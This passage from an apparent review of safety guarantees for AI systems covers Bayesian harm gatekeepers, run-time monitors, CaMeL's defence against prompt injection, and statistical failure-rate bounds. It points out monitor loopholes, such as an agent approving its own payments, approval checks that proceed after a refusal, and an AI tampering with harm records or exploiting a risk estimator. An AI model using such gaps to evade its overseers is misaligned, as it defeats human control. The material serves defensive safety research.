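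One example is a circuit that counts the packets of data in a buffer. The count repeatedly rises from 0 to 7 and falls back to 0. The goal is to prove that the buffer will always become full again and always become empty again. A test can't establish this, because the circuit might get stuck after the test ends.

For the first half of the property, the certificate is a function that falls at every step while the buffer isn't full. Its value is 14 just after the buffer starts to empty, 8 when the buffer is empty and 1 when the buffer is full again. The function takes whole-number values and has a minimum, so it can't fall forever, and the buffer must become full again.

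Giacobbe and colleagues trained small networks, with hidden layers of eight and five units, to act as these functions, using data from random runs of each circuit. An automatic solver then looked for any step, in any run, where the function failed to fall as required. If it found one, they added it to the training data and tried again, which they needed to do in only four cases.

They compared their program with other tools on 194 tasks based on ten circuit designs, with a limit of five hours per task:

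| Tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |

These results show that learned certificates can compete with methods that companies have spent decades improving. However, many of the tasks are larger or smaller versions of the same design, so they are not a random sample of industrial problems. The method failed on all ten tasks for one design, a video controller, because training got stuck before it found a suitable function.

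Checking the certificate took longer than training it on 97% of the tasks, which complicates the premise that checking is easier than finding. Checking was still usually faster than solving the whole problem with an older tool. But because the certificate was a neural network rather than a list of small logical steps, a 300-line program could not check it, and people have to trust the solver instead.

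### Keeping many theories at once

Engineers who don't know which model of the world is right could keep several and learn from experience which is best. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to limit the risk of each action an AI system proposes.

Bengio and colleagues compare their approach to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could outvote the person who is right. Going by the highest risk estimate would never understate the danger, but one member with a wild theory could stop us from doing anything. They therefore use the highest estimate among members whose theories are reasonably plausible.

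More exactly, each theory gives a probability for every possible observation and for the harm from every possible action. The gatekeeper begins with a prior probability for each theory. As observations arrive, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities of theories that predicted them well and lower the others. The updated figures are called posterior probabilities. The gatekeeper then does the following for each proposed action:

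1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It finds the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives for the action.
4. It refuses the action if this figure is above a threshold.

The main theorem bounds the risk that this procedure ever drops the true theory. For a small number δ, such as 5%, if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, that risk is at most δ. If the gatekeeper never drops the true theory, it never underestimates the probability of harm, whatever actions the system proposes and however long it runs.

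For example, suppose the engineers consider three theories about the machine and give each a prior probability of 1/3. In earlier runs, they saw the temperature go up 20 times and down 40 times. This gives the following results for a new run that starts at 3:

| Theory: probability of going up | Posterior probability | Probability of a fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 62.5% | 0.68% |
| 0.4 | 35.4% | 4.2% |
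| 0.5 | 2.1% | 30% |

Averaging over the theories gives a risk of 2.5%. With α = 0.1, the gatekeeper drops the third theory and estimates the risk at 4.2%. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and estimates 30%. If the threshold is 5%, the machine may start in the first two cases but not in the last.

The guarantee is stronger at the stricter setting, α = 0.01, where the true theory survives with a probability of about 97%. At α = 0.1, the guaranteed probability is only about 70%. At least until they had more data, the engineers would have to choose between a setting at which the machine probably can't run and one whose guarantee may well fail.

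The proof uses the same argument as for the certificate function. If the true theory has posterior probability *q*, then 1/*q* is never negative and does not rise on average as data arrive. The probability that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory keeps at least δ times its prior probability, which is enough to keep it in the set.

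### What the theorem assumes

The true theory must be one of those the gatekeeper considers. If the temperature goes up with probability 0.6, none of the three theories is right, and the gatekeeper could become confident in 0.5 and underestimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on the true theory having a nonzero prior probability, and they would like to find bounds that need only partial theories.

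Considering more theories makes it more likely that one of them is true, but gives each a smaller share of the prior probability. Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is high for a detailed theory of the world. For δ = 5%, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³², and the gatekeeper would keep almost any theory the data had not flatly contradicted. Some of those theories would predict that harmless actions lead to disaster. The engineers also can't confirm that their α is small enough, because they don't know which theory is true and so don't know its prior probability.

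A second theorem gives a simpler rule when the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The gatekeeper multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then takes the probability of harm from the theory with the highest product as its estimate. After enough observations, this estimate is never too low, but the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough. The independence assumption also fails for data from an AI system that learns and changes its behaviour.

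To estimate the probability of harm, a system needs data about harm and a way to turn a rule in English into a statement that can be assigned a probability. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to get either, but they do address the risk that an AI system interferes with the records. One theory might predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when the records show harm. The two theories fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so a cautious gatekeeper keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the gatekeeper has a reason to block the first attempt at it.

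### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a small simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a visible list of ten zeros and ones. The machine has a hidden list of the same kind, and a lever's average payout is the number of places where both lists have a one. Random noise affects each payout. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but if a payout exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The researchers designed the game so that the levers with the highest payouts are also the most dangerous.

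Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists corresponds to a theory. The experiment ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared the paper's method with two others. One averages the risk over all theories. The other uses the true probability of an explosion, which a real gatekeeper would not know, to show what a perfect gatekeeper could do.

With a very small α, the method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The experiment confirms that making the method very cautious can make it safe, but gives no clear evidence that it balances safety and reward better than averaging does.

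Another test measured how accurate the estimates were. When α was large, the method still overestimated the risk of most actions, and did so more often than the theorem guarantees. But it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of an explosion. The high overall rate of overestimation came from less dangerous actions, where an error matters less.

Even the perfect gatekeeper allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10%. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns is 93%. The threshold for a single action therefore has to be far lower than the total risk people would accept, particularly for an AI system that takes thousands of actions a day.

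### From 1,024 theories to a Scientist AI

A computer can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but no computer could do this for every plausible theory of the world. Bengio plans to train a neural network to estimate which theories are probable and to produce examples of them. He calls the system he hopes to build a "Scientist AI", because it would explain and predict events instead of pursuing goals of its own. In 2025, he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

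Dalrymple and colleagues expect the network's estimates to approach the correct probabilities as it gets larger or trains for longer. They also suggest training the network to prefer theories that people can inspect, for instance by requiring that a theory can be translated into English and back with little loss. Such a world model would then be at level 2 on their scale.

An estimate that improves with more training is the weakest of the three forms of guarantee. The theorem about dropping theories assumes exact probabilities, and the slot machine was simple enough to calculate them, so neither shows how well a trained network would estimate them. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, and also ask how to stop the AI system that proposes actions from learning to exploit mistakes in the network that estimates the risk of those actions. Relying on a neural network to judge danger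 therefore brings back some of the difficulty that output checking was meant to avoid, though the network has a narrower task.

### Can anyone model the physical world accurately enough?

In 2024, Andrew Dickson objected that people cannot model the physical world accurately enough for such guarantees. Engineers have good equations for the motion of a drone, but nobody has equations that predict how a new molecule will affect everyone who might come into contact with it.

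Better physics would not be enough to solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories of physics are probably accurate for everything that matters to today's AI systems, and that people could in principle build layers of models on top of them and prove each layer consistent with the one below. But they expect this to take an immense amount of computation. They also note that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from the laws of physics. People have to measure those facts, and the measurements will be incomplete.

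They have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. The machine with the dusty fan shows how this works when the engineers know roughly what they are uncertain about. Including uncertainty doesn't help with a cause of fire that never occurred to them. The more the engineers widen the model to allow for surprises, the closer the limit gets to 100%, and near 100% the gatekeeper would refuse nearly everything.

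They also argue that an AI system can only seriously endanger humanity if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires an accurate understanding of the world. If AI systems can have such an understanding, they reason, people should be able to build a good enough world model. This is a reasonable argument that accurate prediction is possible. But a harmful plan can succeed by exploiting a single weakness, while a safety guarantee has to account for all of them. A plan can also succeed through trial and error, without a model that would have predicted each step. And even if an AI system had an excellent model, people might not be able to inspect it.

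Dalrymple and colleagues note that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A company that tests a chatbot and releases it assumes that users will behave roughly as the testers did. A formal world model at least states these assumptions so that regulators and critics can challenge them. This is a good reason to write world models, even imperfect ones, though it doesn't make them accurate.

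The dispute is easier to settle for particular tasks than in general. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so it can be easier to model a system's surroundings than to understand the system. Chess is an extreme case because its rules describe the game completely. Aircraft controllers are a less extreme case, and engineers have written adequate models for some of them by hand.

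Engineers can also change the surroundings to fit the model. If a factory puts a fence around a robot arm and cuts the power whenever someone opens the gate, the model no longer has to predict where people will walk, only how the arm, the fence and the switch will behave. The same approach would work for a general-purpose AI system if its owner limited it to a few well-understood tasks, but it would then no longer be general-purpose in practice.

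## Formal rules enforced on agents while they act

A run-time monitor is a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes against a formal rule before the action takes effect. If the rule forbids the action, the monitor blocks it or substitutes a safe fallback. Such a monitor can protect people without predicting what the agent will do, much as a fence with a cut-off switch does around a robot arm. Unlike a gatekeeper with a world model, it doesn't estimate the probability of harm.

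### Simplex and shielding

Control engineers developed a version of this idea, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It uses one controller that performs well but is too complicated to verify, and another that is simple, cautious and proven to work. The complicated controller normally runs the machine. A monitor switches to the simple one before the machine can reach a state from which the simple one couldn't return it to safety.

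For example, suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and between checks the complicated controller could accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. If it did, the car would cover another 2 metres and then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to start braking if the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away. If the wall were 41 metres away and the monitor waited until the next check, the car could hit it.

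Shielding applies the same principle to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Before training starts, a program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks any state in which every available action might lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. During training, the shield removes any action that might lead from an unmarked state to a marked one. The system always has at least one action left, so it can keep learning without breaking the rule.

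Like the probability bounds, both guarantees hold only relative to a model of what actions do. Nobody has a complete model of what sending an email might lead to, so monitors for language-model agents mostly apply rules to the actions themselves, and usually fall back on refusing or asking a person.

### A rule about payments

Suppose a small company uses an agent to pay its bills, with the rule "no payment above £100 without recorded approval". In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, the rule might look like this:

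```
Always( pay(payee, amount) and amount > 100  ->  approved(payee, amount) )
```

To apply the rule, the monitor needs the payee and the amount, converted into pounds if necessary. It also needs a record of approvals that the agent can read but not change, since otherwise the agent could approve its own payments. Each approval should name one payee and one amount, and the monitor should cancel it after use so that it can't justify a second payment. Every payment has to go through the monitor. If the agent also has the company's card details, it can make payments that the rule doesn't cover.

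Now suppose a supplier's computer sends a reminder for the same £80 invoice every day, and the agent pays it each time. After 12 days, the company has paid £960 for an £80 bill, even though every payment obeyed the rule and nobody was trying to cheat.

The company could add a limit of £200 per payee per week. The monitor would then have to keep a record of earlier payments, and it would block the third one, which would bring the total to £240. But the agent could still waste money every week until somebody noticed. A rule that each invoice can be paid only once would solve this particular problem, but only if somebody thought to add it.

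The agent could also do harm by not paying the electricity bill. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A monitor that can only block actions can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties, because it can't make the agent act.

### What 38 studies achieved

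*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey that first appeared in August, reviews research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. Dantas searched six databases in late May 2026 and selected 38 of the 71 studies he found. The team graded the evidence for nine main claims and gave seven the lowest of four ratings, mostly because each rested on one or two studies in a narrow setting.

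The survey is useful but incomplete. One person selected its studies, which is a weakness, so three of its authors later screened 37 records from a repeated search. They agreed unanimously on 32. They also agreed that the original selection lacked 11 relevant studies, one of which had appeared too late to be included, and that three of the included studies didn't belong.

Dantas and colleagues looked for five qualities in each approach:

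- **Soundness:** it never approves a plan that breaks the rule.
- **Completeness:** it covers the whole plan, not just the next step.
- **Scalability:** it still works for long tasks.
- **Semantic grounding:** the formal rule means what people intended.
- **Utility preservation:** the agent can still do its job.

None of the approaches had all five. Methods that check a plan in advance can cover every step, but only if the plan is fixed before the agent starts. Monitors can handle an agent that plans as it acts, but they can't check steps it hasn't yet proposed.

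A monitor called AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by household robots, and each rule took milliseconds to check. These results show that a monitor can apply given rules quickly and reliably, but not that the rules cover everything that could go wrong.

Dantas and colleagues conclude that run-time monitoring is the only approach that has demonstrably been deployed in production. They describe one such system, LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses. It combines a detector for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, a check on the agent's written reasoning and a scanner for insecure code. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it cut the attack success rate by 90%, to 1.75%. But their survey classifies LlamaFirewall among methods without a single formal basis. Its use at Meta shows that companies find run-time checks practical, but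 it doesn't show that anyone has deployed a monitor with a proven guarantee for a general-purpose agent.

### The verifier tax

Stopping unsafe steps would be of limited use if agents then failed to finish their tasks. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 simulated customer service conversations for an airline and an online shop. A task counted as completed if the company's database ended up in the correct state. It counted as safely completed if the agent also checked the customer's identity before acting, got the customer's confirmation before making any irreversible change and used no made-up details.

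They compared an ordinary agent with one whose actions had to pass a verifier that knew the company's rules. If the verifier rejected an action, it gave a reason and the agent tried again. These are the shares of tasks completed:

| Model and setting | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed safely | Verifier: completed | Verifier: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
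| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

With the verifier, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Sah and colleagues call this extra token use the verifier tax. After most interventions, the agent failed to find a permitted alternative and either repeated itself or stalled.

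In the table from Dantas and colleagues, the share of tasks completed safely (SSR) was very low without the verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with it. This doesn't support their listed finding that "Enforcement reduces SSR". The results do support the weaker claim that blocking unsafe steps doesn't reliably produce safely completed tasks.

They are also weak evidence about formal monitors, because the verifier was the same language model as the agent, with the rules in its prompt. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the third anyway, though this happened in only 28 conversations.

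Sah and colleagues estimate that the verifier caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden proposals in the shop. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where nearly every task this model completed still involved a violation. One likely reason is that the verifier was instructed to approve any search for a customer's record, whereas the later audit counted a search with made-up details as a violation. Sah and colleagues suggest having an ordinary program check that every customer or order number comes from information the agent retrieved. This rule would be easy to formalise and wouldn't depend on a model's judgement.

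The effect of enforcement on task completion may also depend on what happens after a violation. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that steers the model towards a permitted action while the model is still writing its request. With GPT-5, this raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcement can therefore help an agent finish its work, at least in the retail and airline tasks where researchers tested Agent-C.

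### Separating instructions from data

Some rules depend on where information came from. An agent that reads its user's email may follow an instruction in a stranger's message as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits the damage by giving different jobs to two language models.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a request to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. A "privileged" model, which sees the request but not the chat messages, writes a short program to read the messages, extract the address and send the email. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out these steps, using a "quarantined" model to extract the address. The quarantined model has no tools, so it can't send anything itself.

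A stranger's message can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model never reads the message. But the message could affect which address the quarantined model extracts. The interpreter therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before using a tool. A policy might forbid sending email to an address from an untrusted source. That would also stop the agent from emailing Bob at his real address if it had found the address in the chat, so the user might have to supply it.

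Under the guarantee defined in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), untrusted data may affect which branch of the program runs, but only the user's request and other trusted information can determine what the branches are. This is safety by design in the strict sense, but it relies on the interpreter working correctly and doesn't ensure that a summary is accurate or that the user's request is harmless.

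This protection makes agents less capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 professional tasks for teams of agents to carry out together. When every agent ran CaMeL, the teams' task completion rate was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than that of undefended teams. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing the data, so it can't adjust the plan to what the agent finds.

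In a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, prompt injections succeeded in 12.9% of attempts against undefended teams and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent treated data from another as trusted instructions, so a guarantee that holds for each agent does not necessarily hold for the team.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the 949 attempted attacks per model succeeded, and multi-CaMeL reduced completion of the professional tasks by only another 3.2 points on average. The attacks were not very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defence. The experiments also left out policies about data, so they tested only the guarantee about the agents' steps.

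### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them, and a model checker then searches for any path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model can use that path to repair the plan.

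This lets CaMeLoT enforce rules about order and some liveness properties. In one test, an agent investigated security alerts under rules that required it to confirm which computer was affected before disconnecting that computer, and to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows what the extension adds, not how often real plans would need it.

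Another rule was meant to require human approval before drastic actions, but its formula only requires the plan to call the approval-request tool before acting. Unless that tool waits for a "yes", the agent could go ahead after a refusal. The payment rule would have the same flaw if it checked for a request instead of a recorded approval.

Some facts, such as who can read a shared file at that moment, are also unavailable before the plan runs. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce 28 CaMeL policies in CaMeLoT. It could express 22, and they left the other six to CaMeL's run-time checks. They also ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 and CaMeLoT 51, and both blocked the plan in 17. Some of the failures were due to bad plans, but the blocked tasks show that strict rules can interfere with legitimate work.

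*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical account of systems like CaMeL, warns that designers often relax a guarantee to keep a system usable, and that reviewers need to examine exactly what was relaxed. For instance, a policy's decision to block an action may depend on secret data, so anyone who sees the block learns something about the secret. Many guarantees deliberately allow a leak of this size.

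### FormalJudge

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses formal rules to judge what an agent has already done. A language model breaks the user's request into simple facts to look for in the record of the agent's actions. Software reads some of these facts directly from the record, and a language model supplies the rest. The system then writes the requirements in Dafny, and an automatic solver checks whether the facts satisfy them.

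In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent stays within budget by booking a $450 flight and a $300 hotel, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March. The solver detects the mismatch, which a language model reading a long record might overlook.

Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% over using a language model as the judge. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents more than 90% of the time. This suggests that breaking a judgement into small questions helps, even when the judge is much weaker than the agent.

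However, FormalJudge overstates its verdicts by describing them as mathematical guarantees. The proof covers only the step from the facts, which a language model extracts, to the verdict. If the model misread the arrival date as 15 March, the solver would prove that the trip met the requirements. The accuracy figures also measure agreement with a majority vote of three language models, not with people or known outcomes. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was the judge in the main comparison. FormalJudge may be a good way to audit agents, but it doesn't block actions or give a proven limit on how often its verdicts are wrong.

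### From actions to consequences

A monitor's guarantee can cover only the actions its designers have listed. Listing them is manageable for an agent with ten tools, each with a clear function, but an agent that can run any command on a computer has too many possible actions to list.

The guarantees also cover only short stretches of activity. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long programming task can take hundreds. ProbGuard, another system in their survey, aims to predict violations further ahead by learning from past runs how an agent's situation tends to change. In tests on self-driving cars, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and agents still completed 80.4% of the tasks. But its predictions may fail when conditions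 differ from those in the runs it learned from.

Even a perfect monitor would guarantee little about the consequences of the actions it permits. The payment monitor could guarantee that no unapproved payment above £100 goes through it, but not that an £80 payment goes to an honest supplier or that the company will have enough left for wages at the end of the month. Someone could write a rule for the bank balance, but the payment request doesn't contain the facts needed to judge whether the supplier is honest.

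## Failure rates estimated from tests

No formal rule can determine whether a supplier is honest, but the company could test its payment agent on a few thousand invoices, some of them fraudulent, and count how often it pays a fraudster. The test requires someone who can recognise a failure, but no proof or model of the world. The company can then use the count to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated level of confidence.

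### What a clean test shows

Suppose the agent handles *n* test invoices without a mistake. If it fails on each one independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", the failure rate after *n* clean trials is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, 3,000 clean invoices give a limit of one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

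The 95% is how often the test would catch a bad agent. If a regulator tested 1,000 agents that all failed slightly more often than the limit, about 50 of them would pass by luck. The share of passing agents that are good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how many bad ones people submit.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, though it can make these side effects look more common than they are, because 3/*n* is only an upper limit. The rule also applies to subgroups. If a trial has 3,000 patients but only 300 are over 80, the limit for the over-80s is one in 100. Similarly, if a chatbot gives three million good answers in testing but only 3,000 are about doses of medicine, the limit for those questions is one in 1,000.

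The word "probably" in Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example leaves room for a lot of uncertainty. A car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. By the same rule, the car would have to drive three million miles without a failure to give 95% confidence that its rate is below one per million miles.

To show that a chatbot fails on fewer than one query in a million, its developer would need about three million trials without a failure. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, 1.2 billion queries would still produce about 1,200 failures. To be 95% confident that those queries would produce fewer than one failure on average, the developer would need 3.6 billion trials without a failure, three times the number of queries.

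### Aircraft software and the billion-hour target

Aerospace engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

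By the rule of three, showing that one system meets the target would take three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that only just met it:

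| Copies running at once | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone should believe after a test with no failures. If the person starts with no idea of the failure rate, then after *t* failure-free hours the chance of another *s* failure-free hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a chatbot that has completed three million trials without a failure has only about a one in 400 chance of getting through its next 1.2 billion queries without one.

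Someone with other evidence, such as a proof that covers every input, can start with more confidence, but then the confidence comes mostly from that evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants a system that will probably run for a million hours without failing, and has time to test it for 1,000. The engineer essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system will probably last that long.

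Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait by much. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to 0.08% after the sixth. From this trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear early, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new bug. A developer who retrains a chatbot after a failure has a new model, and can't simply add the old model's clean trials to the new one's.

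Engineers also hoped to reach very low failure rates by combining several imperfect programs. Suppose a company puts two filters on a chatbot and each misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If they failed independently, both would miss one in a million. But suppose 1% of harmful answers are hard to spot, and each filter misses a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each filter still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments with separately written programs, a second version helped, but far less than independence would imply.

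### Why language models are easier to test and harder to mark

The enormous waiting times don't apply directly to chatbots. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs per second, so it processes a vast number of them in a billion hours of flight. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can be feasible when a system receives few inputs and runs much faster in tests than in use. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their wait of over a million years falls to 1.3 years. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a chatbot on separate prompts, which makes three million trials feasible.

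Someone still has to decide whether each answer was a failure. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that the basic message of their earlier paper still held. Faster computers had allowed much longer simulated tests, but this shifted the doubt to the software that runs the tests and judges the results. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for.

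Three million chatbot answers are too many for people to read carefully, so developers often use another language model to judge them. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no detected failures doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If it always misses one type of failure, such as a subtle error in a legal argument, then no number of clean trials can establish an upper limit on how often that failure occurs.

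### Certifying a model on a defined set of prompts

A developer can make a more precise claim by defining the set of prompts it covers. *Lumos* (2025) calls such claims probabilistic specifications. For example, a specification might require at least a 99% probability of a safe response to prompts from a collection designed to provoke harm. The tester draws prompts at random from the collection, counts the safe responses and calculates a range that contains the true probability with, say, 95% confidence.

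The standard calculation is the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to tests with failures. To get an upper limit, it finds the failure rate at which so few failures would occur only 5% of the time. For 1,000 prompts, the results are:

| Failures seen | Failure rate in the test | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
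| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

A model with three failures would therefore meet the 99% requirement, while one with ten would not. These limits are exact, and calculating them requires no knowledge of the network. Its size doesn't matter either, which is a great advantage over methods that prove theorems about the network's parameters.

The calculation assumes that the tester draws each prompt independently. If 3,000 prompts consist of 30 questions, each worded 100 ways, and the model nearly always responds the same way to every wording of a question, the test provides little more information than 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about one in 10 instead of one in 1,000.

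The guarantee also covers only the collection of prompts used for the test. If a program generates them from templates, the guarantee applies to prompts from those templates, in the same proportions. This can be useful for comparing two models or checking that an update hasn't made a model worse, but the guarantee doesn't extend to real users' questions, which don't come from the templates.

### Conformal methods

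Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold that limits future errors. Suppose a company wants to remove false claims from a chatbot's answers. It collects 999 past answers in which people have marked every claim as true or false, and software gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. The company then does the following:

1. For each past answer, it records the highest score that any false claim received, or 0 if there were no false claims.
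2. It ranks these 999 scores and takes the 50th highest, which might be 0.8.
3. In every new answer, it deletes all claims with a score of 0.8 or lower.

After the deletions, a new answer can contain a false claim only if its highest-scoring false claim scores above 0.8. If the new answer comes from the same source as the old ones, this score is equally likely to hold any rank among all 1,000. It has a 50/1,000 chance of being in the top 50, so at most 5% of new answers will still contain a false claim.

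This works even if the confidence scores are poor, but the software then deletes more text. If more than 5% of past answers contained a false claim with the maximum score of 1, the threshold would be 1 and the software would delete everything. Mohri and Hashimoto, who proposed this use of conformal methods in 2024, obtained guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

A failure rate of 10% to 20% is tolerable for some research tools but not for a system that can kill people. Setting a lower limit on the failure rate requires more data. With 999 past answers, the strictest threshold is the highest score on the list, which limits the failure rate to one in 1,000. A limit of one in a million would require people to mark 999,999 answers.

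The guarantee assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. This assumption fails if users start to ask about new subjects. It can also fail if the guarantee leads people to trust the filtered answers and ask harder questions. The 5% is also an average over all answers, so the error rate could be 1% for questions about geography and 40% for questions about tax.

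### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers who see no failures can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from zero without running billions of prompts, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer trials to estimate how often rare failures occur.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a small transformer would choose a particular next token when given random input. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens, such as jumbled English words or fragments of Python code. The true probabilities, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not produce the token even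 once.

One approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for it. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer only when the prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester who knows this can put the word in half of 1,000 test prompts. The word is then 500,000 times as common as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts produce a dangerous answer, the estimated failure rate is 100/1,000 ÷ 500,000, or one in five million. Ordinary sampling would need about five million prompts to find one failure.

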